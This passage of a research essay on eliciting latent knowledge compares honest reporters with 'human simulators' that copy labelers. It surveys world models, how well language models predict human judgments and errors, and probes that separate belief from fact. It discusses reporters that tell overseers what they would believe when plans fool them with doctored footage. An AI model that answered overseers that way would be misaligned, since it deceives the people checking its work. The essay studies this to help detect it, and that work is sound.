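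General video predictors for robots also encode a lot about human bodies. In *Human-JEPA*, Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026) froze V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the V-JEPA 2 model used in the robot-arm experiments, and trained small probes on its activations. On a standard test of locating body joints, one probe scored 0.614 out of 1, compared with 0.591 for a specialist image model 2.7 times the size. Another probe correctly identified 70.8% of actions, and 79.6% of those involving two people.

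Wei and colleagues then trained the predictor further on videos of people. The joint score rose slightly, to 0.620, but action recognition fell to 68.2%, with a 2.3-point spread between two training runs. Further training in predicting people's movements didn't reliably make their actions easier to recognize.

Unlike these video predictors, the world model in Dreamer, a line of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns to predict rewards as well as observations. In most published experiments, a game or simulator computes the reward, so no human judgment is involved. If a human overseer supplied the reward, the reward predictor would be a model of that person's judgments, deliberately built in by engineers.

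### Whether a pedestrian has noticed the car

Researchers who forecast pedestrians for self-driving cars have long treated attention as a clue. Two data sets dominate this work. JAAD has 346 clips, according to *TrajFusionNet* (2025). The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that JAAD's labels record whether a pedestrian looks at the approaching vehicle and how she responds. PIE is larger but covers only Toronto in clear weather. It labels the intention to cross separately from the act of crossing. Video doesn't show intention directly, so unless someone asks the pedestrian, the label records what an observer inferred from watching her. A forecaster trained on such labels partly learns how observers interpret pedestrians, rather than what pedestrians intend.

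*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a typical forecaster, which uses a person's track and posture and the car's motion to predict what she will do. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) gave this task to models that process both images and text. Adding the car's speed, its changes over time and prompts about timing raised accuracy by up to 19.8%. This gain is equally consistent with a model that works out what the pedestrian can see coming and with one that has only learned that people wait when cars are fast.

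In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), simulated pedestrians with restricted vision learned to cross a road by trial and error. When they were also penalized for moving fast, they learned to watch the oncoming vehicle. Without that penalty, they could dash across, and their gaze stayed roughly centered. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) used similar training to reproduce human hesitation, evasive changes of speed, and choices about which gaps in traffic to accept. The simulated pedestrians learned to watch traffic when doing so affected the outcome. Similarly, a video predictor would probably learn about people's attention when it affects the frames being predicted.

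The most direct evidence about gaze comes from outside traffic. *Gaze World Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used clips from television shows and videos of children playing to test whether a model could detect when a given person's gaze moved to or from another person. A classifier on V-JEPA 2.1's frozen activations, with a box marking the person's head, reached an average precision of 69.8 out of 100. A full model with the same size of video encoder, trained on labeled gaze, reached 88.7, but it also received a close-up of the head, which could account for part of the gap. A general video predictor seems to encode something about shifts of attention, though training on gaze can add much more.

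Zhang and colleagues also found that learning to predict the scene helps a model track gaze. Training the model to predict upcoming scene features as well as gaze improved its score on a four-way version of the detection test by 1.9 points on average over three runs. Its forecasts of where people would look during the next second had 15.6% less error on the television clips, and 11% less on the play videos, than a baseline that assumes gaze doesn't move. These results are encouraging for the idea that world models will track what people notice, but many of the faces are much closer to the camera than a pedestrian at an intersection would be. A person can also look straight at a car and misjudge its speed, so locating her gaze doesn't establish what she believes.

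*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests what driving networks encode about other vehicles, with a design that could also be used to study what they encode about people. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained linear probes to read from a network's activations which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They compared each probe with one trained on the raw input to isolate what the network's own processing had added. Networks that drove well by the usual scores often formed the prediction too late in near-collisions. When the researchers edited the activations to correct a wrong prediction, the network's planned path often became safer, which is evidence that the network used the information as well as containing it.

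The same design could be used to test whether a model encodes if a pedestrian has seen the car, or what an annotator will say about a clip, instead of the vehicle's position. Nobody appears to have published the annotator version for a driving or robotics world model. The argument that video-only models lack an overseer model is therefore based on what their training losses require, without measurements to support it.

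### How knowledge of labelers could still get in

That case also covers only models trained purely on video, and many current systems contain something trained on human text.

Captions and other descriptions give a world model its weakest connection to labelers. GAIA-2 accepts codes from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, so engineers can describe in words the scene they want, such as a mountain or coastal road. GAIA-2 learns which scenes go with which codes, but it doesn't learn to answer questions, and CLIP's weights aren't part of it.

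NVIDIA's Cosmos family uses language much more heavily. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes the 2.5 generation, which included one version for seven-camera driving video and another that predicts what follows from a robot's actions. For the next generation, described in *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA captioned its images and videos with two specially trained vision-language models, which fill in a fixed form covering subjects, background, lighting, motion and interactions. Captions mostly mention what a viewer can make out, so the generator is trained on a vast number of examples of what an observer would report about a scene and what the observer would leave out. The observer here is another AI system, whose habits derive from human text and labels.

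A text-trained backbone contributes more than captions do. NVIDIA built the two released sizes of Cosmos 3 from Qwen3-VL, a model already trained on text and images. One set of weights handles language and visual understanding, another generates video, sound and actions, and the two interact in every layer. A reporter attached to such a network could draw on a component that already answers questions about a clip in the way a person would write the answer. In the earlier arithmetic, this would shrink both the missing part of the labeler model and what is needed to aim it. How much they shrink depends on how accurately language models predict people's judgments, which the next section covers.

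Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a comparable arrangement in the company's cars. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, so knowledge from text can contribute directly to the forecast of a pedestrian's behavior. Waymo also adapts the same foundation model into three separate networks: one that drives, one that simulates traffic, and a "Critic" that evaluates driving. Because the networks are separate, the simulator needn't contain the Critic's standards.

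Human judgments can also be training targets. Cosmos 3's language component learned from about 13,500 answers that human graders gave about 1,000 generated videos. The graders answered "yes", "no" or "unclear" to questions about things like anatomy, plausible motion and physical common sense. To predict "unclear" correctly, a network has to represent something about what those graders could not make out. Of the driving and robotics systems described here, this one comes closest to modeling particular labelers. But the graders' answers were presumably correct for most of the videos, so high accuracy wouldn't show whether the network had learned to predict the correct answer or the graders' answer.

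The Cosmos 3 data also include more than 10,000 driving videos with human-labeled explanations of the driver's decisions. NVIDIA added about 1.1 million videos labeled by vision-language models. A reporter that learned to copy its labelers on that mixture would mostly be copying those models rather than people.

Supervisors might also appear in the footage. Suppose a robot's training video shows a technician who presses a stop button whenever the arm is about to spill something. To forecast the next frames, the predictor must forecast when she will press it, which depends on what she can see and what she considers dangerous. Modeling her judgment better therefore lowers the predictor's loss. If she also labels the reporter's training clips, the predictor has had direct practice at modeling one of the labelers.

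When remote operators steer robots to record demonstrations, their choice of actions similarly reveals something about them. Modeling the operator is less useful for a predictor that receives these actions as input, because it doesn't have to predict them. GAIA-2 receives the car's speed and steering as input, but training often omits them, and the network then has to infer what the driver did.

Some of the Cosmos 3 material shows people working around a machine. It includes 398,000 question-and-answer conversations about robot-assisted surgery, with images from operating-room cameras, the robot's camera and console displays. The questions concern tools, actions, surgical steps and how many people are present. None concerns what the surgeon thinks of how the operation is going, and *Cosmos 3* doesn't describe a test of whether the model could predict that.

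### A collision outside the camera's view

Suppose a delivery van has a single camera, facing forward. A man on the sidewalk walks toward the van and leaves the right edge of the picture. He steps into the road beside the van just as it turns right, and the rear wheel hits him. The predicted video shows him leaving the frame and then the street swinging past, so a labeler who watches it answers "no" to the question "Did the van hit anyone?" The blind spots would be much smaller on Wayve's test vehicles, which have five or six cameras covering all directions.

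An honest answer depends on whether the predictor represents the collision at all. Representing it improves prediction if the collision affects later frames, for instance because the van jolts or passers-by run toward it. But GAIA-2's training clips last two seconds, and PV-WM forecasts one second. If the clip ends before the camera records any consequence, the predictor can stop representing the man once he leaves the frame without increasing its training error. It would then resemble the color-only model in the hot-wax experiment, which lacked the information the safety program needed.

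Suppose instead that longer clips have taught the predictor to follow people it can no longer see. The two reporters then need the following.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What it must work out | Whether the man's body and the van touch | What a viewer of the video would answer |
| What a video-only predictor supplies free | The man's path after he leaves the frame, and the van's path and outline | The predicted video, and features that mark visible people and vehicles |
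| What a text-trained backbone adds | What "hit" and "anyone" mean | How people describe and judge such scenes |
| What it must learn from labels | Which internal variables stand for people out of view, and what counts as contact | What these labelers notice, what they assume about people who leave the frame, and their instructions |
| Answer | Yes | No |

A reporter could behave like a human simulator here even if the predictor had no overseer model, because the question is narrow enough for a simple rule to imitate the labeler's answers. The rule "say yes if a person and the van touch somewhere in the picture" would reproduce nearly all the labels, and a small classifier could apply it to visible features without modeling anyone's mind. So the break-even formula may not favor the direct translator, even though a video-only predictor lacks most of what makes up a labeler.

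A model's stored knowledge of labelers matters more as the questions get broader. No simple visual rule will reproduce people's answers to "Was the driver careless?" or "Did she realize the van was turning?" A reporter that copies those answers would have to learn from labels how people assign blame and read intentions, unless the model already stored that knowledge. A text-trained backbone could supply much of it. But it could also help the direct translator interpret the question, so replacing a video-only predictor with one like Cosmos 3 wouldn't show which reporter is easier to learn.

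For the van, a practical way for designers to separate the reporters is to simulate the accident and take the label from the simulator, which records where every body is whether or not a camera sees it. On a hidden collision labeled this way, the direct translator gives the right answer, unlike the visible-contact rule. NVIDIA already derives some of Cosmos 3's training answers from a simulator's record of object positions, and it trains the model on simulated crashes between vehicles.

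A reporter might still learn to use the hidden state only for clips that look simulated, and to answer as a viewer would for real ones. NVIDIA processes its simulated crash clips with another Cosmos model to vary their appearance, which might make that shortcut harder to learn if the results look enough like real footage. The remedy covers only accidents that engineers think to simulate, but the worrying plans in the SmartVault are ones no person would have thought of.

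## How well language models predict human judgments

During training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. People wrote most of those words, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which people write it, whether or not it is true. Suppose that in a set of quiz transcripts, 60% of contestants name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 40% name Sydney. A model that predicts this split has an average loss of 0.97 bits per answer, while one that puts 99% on Canberra and 1% on Sydney has a loss of 2.67 bits. To reach the lower loss, a model has to predict how often contestants get the answer wrong. Models get plenty of practice at predicting mistakes, since training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths,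 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes.

Modeling beliefs and approval lowers the loss in the same way. The next line of a novel may depend on what a character hasn't found out yet, and the star rating at the end of a film review depends on whether the reviewer liked the film. Some text is even closer to a labeler's work, such as annotation guidelines with rulings on borderline cases, published data sets that pair each item with its label, and product reviews with scores. Training on such text includes predicting a judgment from a description of the thing judged.

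*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) compares Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, to someone reading a story about a person in an experiment and guessing how it continues. The paper uses the comparison to argue that Centaur is not a general theory of the mind. But a reporter can copy labelers without such a theory, because it only needs a good guess at what the labeler will say next.

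### Group averages

Researchers have mostly tested such guesses on groups. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond to each version of an experiment, and used the difference between the simulated responses as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the collection.

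Memorized results can't explain this success, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. It was also less accurate on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though still about as accurate as experts' pooled predictions.

Interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, seem harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. A labeler's blind spots may well be interactions. For example, she might catch a fake diamond in poor light or in a short clip, but miss it when the clip is both short and poorly lit.

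Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, put 20 data sets of human answers into one format, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models on them. Their score uses total variation distance (TVD), the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to make two distributions match. If *P* is the distribution of people's answers, *Q* the model's prediction and *U* an even spread over the options, the score is:

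*S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))*

For example, if people split 70/30 on a question and the model predicts 62/38, the model is off by 0.08 and an even spread is off by 0.20, so the score is 60. (Hu and colleagues average the even spread's distance over each data set.) The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero, meaning they predicted worse than an even spread. Models did best on stated opinions and worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. On Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and humor ratings, even the leading models often did worse than an even spread.

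Larger models scored higher, but extra reasoning before the answer did not raise scores. Across eight models, scores had a 0.94 correlation with results on a test of broad academic knowledge. This suggests that models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, should do better.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested two much newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, giving each a few examples. On new survey questions, their average distances from the real distributions were 0.037 and 0.033, which means they assigned three or four respondents in every hundred to the wrong answer. However, much of this accuracy may come from information about how a whole country answers. On another set of questions, using the national figures for every group gave an error of only 0.056, compared with 0.045 for the paper's own specialized system.

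Accuracy also varies across populations. On questions chosen because groups answer them differently, the leading models in *SimBench* lost 9.9 points when simulating people with a given level of religious practice, but only 1.2 when simulating people of a given gender. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of published field experiments with about 78% accuracy, and did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western countries. How accurately a model predicts its overseers may therefore depend on where a company hires its labelers.

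### What instruction tuning changes

Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. On questions where people mostly agree, the training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the models predicted people better before the training.

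Next-word prediction heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people write, so the model learns to cover the whole range of opinion. Reinforcement learning instead rewards it for concentrating on one highly rated answer, even if other answers are common.

So a reporter built on an untuned model may start with better information about how labelers disagree. If the designers train it only on the majority's label, that information helps little, and the tuned model's advantage on questions where labelers agree matters more.

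### Individual people

A model can predict the average of people's labels well while getting each person wrong. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults for a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer, followed by surveys and experiments. In the current version of the study, they give this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and have it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as each participant would. They withheld each person's answers to the target questions and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

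| How the answer is predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, given the interview and surveys | 69.0% |
| The same Qwen model, fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

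Demographics improved predictions by only about one point over always guessing the most common answer. With the interview and surveys, Opus closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They gave a model, usually GPT-4.1, each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the person and this "digital twin" new questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. Switching to other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

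The questions explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, which people also discuss in a long interview. They estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, which were often far from anything in the person's file. They also used a harder measure, whether the twins ranked the participants in the right order on each question.

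A reporter is more like the fine-tuned model in the table than the twins, because it trains on many answers from the same labelers to the same kind of question. Park and colleagues' fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by six points. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. Their strongest model's predictions for completely unseen studies became 36% more aligned with the distributions of people's answers. Tests that only prompt a model may therefore underestimate how well a trained reporter could copy people.

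Simulated people also vary less than real people. In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the participants' did. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation was 70% of the real one for simulations based on demographics, and 87% for those based on interviews and surveys. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Richer information may correct much of this. When Park and colleagues' simulations used interviews and surveys, the gaps in accuracy by income and education were no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers.

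### From known tasks to new ones

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict individual choices. Its training data came from 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. On people whose data was left out of training, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialist models from psychology. This means that Centaur gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for the original Llama.

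Some of this ability carried over to new tasks. Centaur still beat Llama and the specialist model when the experimenters replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they gave a gambling task three options instead of two. The benefit was smaller on general simulation, where Centaur scored 8.5 on *SimBench* and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 16.6.

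Centaur is usually given a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, which makes the task easier. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested whether it could generate realistic behavior by itself, and found that its behavior lacked patterns that the experiments were designed to measure. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, where the sorting rule changes without warning, Centaur kept using the old rule far more often than people do. A specialist model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

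*Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that models that predict behavior from task descriptions can fail badly under new experimental conditions, sometimes predicting the reverse of the true relationship. Standard validation missed these failures. A reporter in the SmartVault must generalize in a similar way, from clips that people judge correctly to plans that fool them. If its model of the labeler fails on those plans, its answers will be neither honest nor an accurate copy of what a labeler would say.

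### Annotators and model judges

Studies of annotators come closest to the reporter's task. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) used 3,057 items, and all the annotators agreed on only 42% of them. Language models predicted the combined label well but had trouble with individual annotators' labels. In one case, two of five annotators chose label 1 and three chose 0, but the model predicted 0 for all five.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems built specifically to predict human judgments. They learn a short list of numbers for each annotator and combine it with a representation of the item to predict that annotator's label. The method works for thousands of annotators, even if each has labeled only a few items. Engineers who build such a system deliberately create an overseer model of particular labelers. A reporter could learn a similar model on its own if its training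 data reveal who gave each label.

No method can predict a label perfectly when the annotators are inconsistent. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models disagreed on 10–20% of samples when annotating safety data. The paper cites earlier evidence that human annotators disagree even more.

A larger literature compares people with model judges, which are language models that developers prompt to score another model's outputs. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges matched human preferences in general conversation more than 80% of the time. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later studies found that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. They also found that a judge can be highly consistent even when its scores are only weakly related to people's scores.

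The most useful comparisons also report how well people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators decide whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on 135 examples. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on answers to questions about culture. The first two measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the third uses a correlation.

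| Study | What was scored | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Rule violations | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Memorization | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Task quality | 0.42 | 0.47 |

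On these tasks the judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other, but they do worse on matters of taste. On two rubrics in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that were more subjective, the correlation between judges and people was only 58% and 66% of the correlation between people. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores correlated with those of three raters at 0.58 for generated images but only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for invented acronyms. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of 300 samples of chatbot behavior and reports correlations from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement improved when the researchers averaged the ratings for each chatbot.

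Comparing a judge with an average of human opinions can make the judge look better than it is. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a judge tracked the average of 16 experts more closely than single experts tracked one another. But an average of 16 opinions has much less random variation than a single opinion, so it is easier to match. The table's expert comparison has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it compares the judge with the combined label of five people.

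### When people are wrong

A human simulator gives different answers from a direct translator only where people err. If labelers are right about 95 of 100 clips, a model that labels every clip correctly will match 95 of their labels, even if it has learned nothing about people. Only the other five clips test whether it can also predict the labelers. Most studies of agreement don't report such cases separately. Little research focuses on mistakes, and most of it uses exam questions.

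In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard students would find 4,183 questions from medical, English and college-entrance exams, given each question's text and correct answer. The rank correlation between the models' estimates and real students' results averaged 0.28. It was 0.44 for GPT-4.1, the best model, and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. The models agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and the stronger ones overestimated what students could do. The mean correlation rose to 0.35 when the researchers had models answer as weak, average or strong students and averaged the resulting estimates.

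Li and colleagues call the main obstacle a "curse of knowledge". Questions that many students get wrong are often trivial for a model, which keeps solving them even when prompted to act as a weak student. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) found a related problem with newer medical questions. A model that answers nearly everything correctly makes too few errors to show which questions people find hard. Its estimates were too inaccurate to replace trials with real candidates.

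Role-play worked better in Acquaye, Huang and colleagues' *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026). They had open models answer 631 American school mathematics questions as 300 students of varying ability, and compared the share of correct answers with national results. Combining the three best models gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade. Models that were worse at mathematics generally made better simulated students. When they asked models directly what percentage of students would succeed, the correlation was close to zero. The models evidently contained information about students that a direct question didn't bring out, and a trained reporter might be able to use such information too.

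However, these simulated students didn't reliably make the same mistakes as real ones. Acquaye and colleagues found that the most popular wrong answer in the simulation was also the most popular among real students 31–47% of the time, depending on the model. Picking at random among the wrong options would match 25–33% of the time, so the weakest models were at about chance level. The paper puts chance at 20–25%, but the correct option can't count as a match. A reporter that copies labelers has to predict the labeler's specific wrong answer, which is harder than predicting that she is likely to be wrong. If the question has only two possible answers, as in "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", predicting the error is enough.

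Simulations also tend to be too rational. Peng and colleagues' twins often showed perfect knowledge where people didn't. They failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. They showed people's usual preference for a preselected option in a classic experiment, but not in a new version of it. The model had probably read about the classic result, so reproducing a textbook bias is weak evidence that it can predict mistakes in a new setting. In Park and colleagues' study, basing simulations on interviews and surveys did not reduce their excess rationality in five games played for money.

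*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared mistakes on 56 reasoning tasks and found that people and models made similar kinds of errors in similar proportions, though the order of the material affected models less consistently. This doesn't establish that a model can predict when a given person will make a mistake. Centaur offers some evidence closer to prediction. In a study where participants had to guess the moves of either a person or an artificial agent, Centaur correctly guessed 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones, and the participants had difficulty with the artificial agent too.

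### Mistakes from missing evidence

The labeler in the SmartVault reasons sensibly from a video that somebody has doctored. To predict her mistake, a model only has to work out what the video appears to show, whereas predicting a student's error requires it to reproduce a gap in skill or a misconception. The poor results on exam questions are therefore little reassurance that a reporter would fail to copy the labeler. The curse of knowledge might still interfere if the reporter couldn't keep the hidden theft out of its estimate of what she believes. Probes can test whether a network stores the theft separately from her belief about it.

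Other mistakes by overseers may also follow simple cues. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from the people who evaluate a model's answers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that users' ratings of AI systems followed the users' expectations more than the systems' performance. A reporter could copy the preference for fluent, well-referenced answers with a simple rule, as in the delivery-van example.

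None of these studies tests whether a model shown doctored footage can predict what a viewer would conclude. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) comes closest. It had 19 undergraduates and three language models judge the same answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems, some with a written justification and some without, and measured how often the models and students agreed. A test for an overseer model would measure how often a model that can solve the problems itself agrees with the students on the answers they misjudged.

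## What probes find inside language models about other people's beliefs

Suppose a language model reads a story in which a thief swaps the vault's diamond for a fake and the guard doesn't notice. If the model stores the diamond's real location separately from where the guard thinks it is, a reporter attached to the model could learn to read either one. Researchers have looked for this separation mostly in open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, where they can inspect and edit every activation.

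### What the barista thinks is in the pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories about people who may or may not notice a change. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", which could be true, believed by Noor, both or neither.

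The researchers took activations from the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. The truth probes were accurate on many heads. The belief probes did no better than chance on most heads, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they exceeded 80% accuracy on stories they hadn't been trained on.

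Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these activations affect the model's answers. They trained a probe to predict both whether the character believes a statement and whether it is true, then used it to push the best heads' activations in the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". On questions about characters who had missed the change, Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66%, while random pushes left it at 33%. Its accuracy on characters who had seen the change fell from 95% to 85%. The same method raised DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The push may mostly have made DeepSeek favor one kind of answer without improving how it tracks beliefs.

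Similar probes work on models that process images and video as well as text. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found many attention heads in such models that accurately capture a protagonist's belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that belief representations become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. It also warns that models can do worse on belief tests when the format changes slightly.

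### One store for the value, another place for the choice

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about both what someone believes and what is true, but not how the model keeps the two apart. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They had models complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Their main tests used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

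The researchers searched for a small part of the activations that controls the color in the answer. To test a candidate, they copied its contents from a run with a different color and checked whether the answer changed to match. A part they had found by changing the color Anna believed also changed the model's answer about the real color, with 87–95% of its full effect. This part seems to hold a color without marking whether it is Anna's belief or the real color.

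The model chooses between the two colors elsewhere, at the last word of the question. There, the researchers copied in a different small part of the activations from a sentence about someone's belief about another object. The model's answer switched from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed it was, and never to the other object's color. A separate part switched answers from the believed color to the real one.

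Steele and colleagues also deleted these parts during ordinary runs, with nothing copied in. In OLMo-2, deleting the part for beliefs cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and deleting the part for reality cut correct answers about the real color from 100% to 2%. Deleting a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is better evidence that the model uses these parts than a successful probe would be, because deleting them changes the model's normal answers.

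In the same study, a linear probe on the color words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified with perfect accuracy whether a color came from the belief or the reality sentence. But the part of the activations that controls the color did not distinguish between the two, and the choice between them happened later. The probe result alone could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the model separates belief from fact at the color words.

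The models could also infer a belief from what a character had seen. If Carol watches Anna paint the cup blue but misses Ben painting it red, Carol should think it is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the belief Qwen2.5-7B attributed to her in 99% of cases. Inferred beliefs largely used the same store as stated ones. This matters for the SmartVault because nobody writes down what the labeler believes, so a model has to infer it from the video she watched.

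These results suggest that, for a reporter, reading a character's belief may be about as easy as reading the fact. The model already has a small switch for each, so a direct translator and a human simulator would need pointers of about the same length. When the text ended with "The cup is", the models usually gave the real color, which slightly favors honest answers. But these texts state the real color outright and name the person whose belief is in question. A vault predictor would have to infer the theft, and its input would not mention the labeler.

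### Searching for knowledge without labels

If labels can teach a reporter to copy people, designers might try to find a model's knowledge without them. The 2022 work by Burns and colleagues on reading truth from activations used a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". A probe assigns them probabilities *p⁺* and *p⁻*, and training minimizes:

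*L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when the probe gives one answer a probability of zero. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to be this consistent.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the criterion that contrast-consistent search uses to find a probe. Let *h* be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, on any basis. A probe that outputs *p⁺ = h* when a question is answered "yes" and *p⁻ = 1 − h* when it is answered "no" makes both terms of the loss zero. Whether a labeler would say yes is such a feature, so a human simulator satisfies the criterion as well as an honest reporter does.

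The proof shows that such probes have the lowest possible loss, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method and two other unsupervised ones on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They gave the model movie reviews, adding at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each. The resulting classifiers accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

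In a subtler test, the text never stated Alice's opinion of the final example. It showed her classifying topics correctly except for companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Over 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers on companies. The other two methods mostly gave the right topic.

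These experiments don't prove that Chinchilla contained a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the movie test, a probe might only detect whether Alice's word matches the final word of the text. The methods also detected the words "Banana" and "Shed" when the researchers added one or the other to each text, so they seem to find whatever is most prominent. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well in all the experiments, so the facts could be read from the model even though consistency alone didn't identify them.

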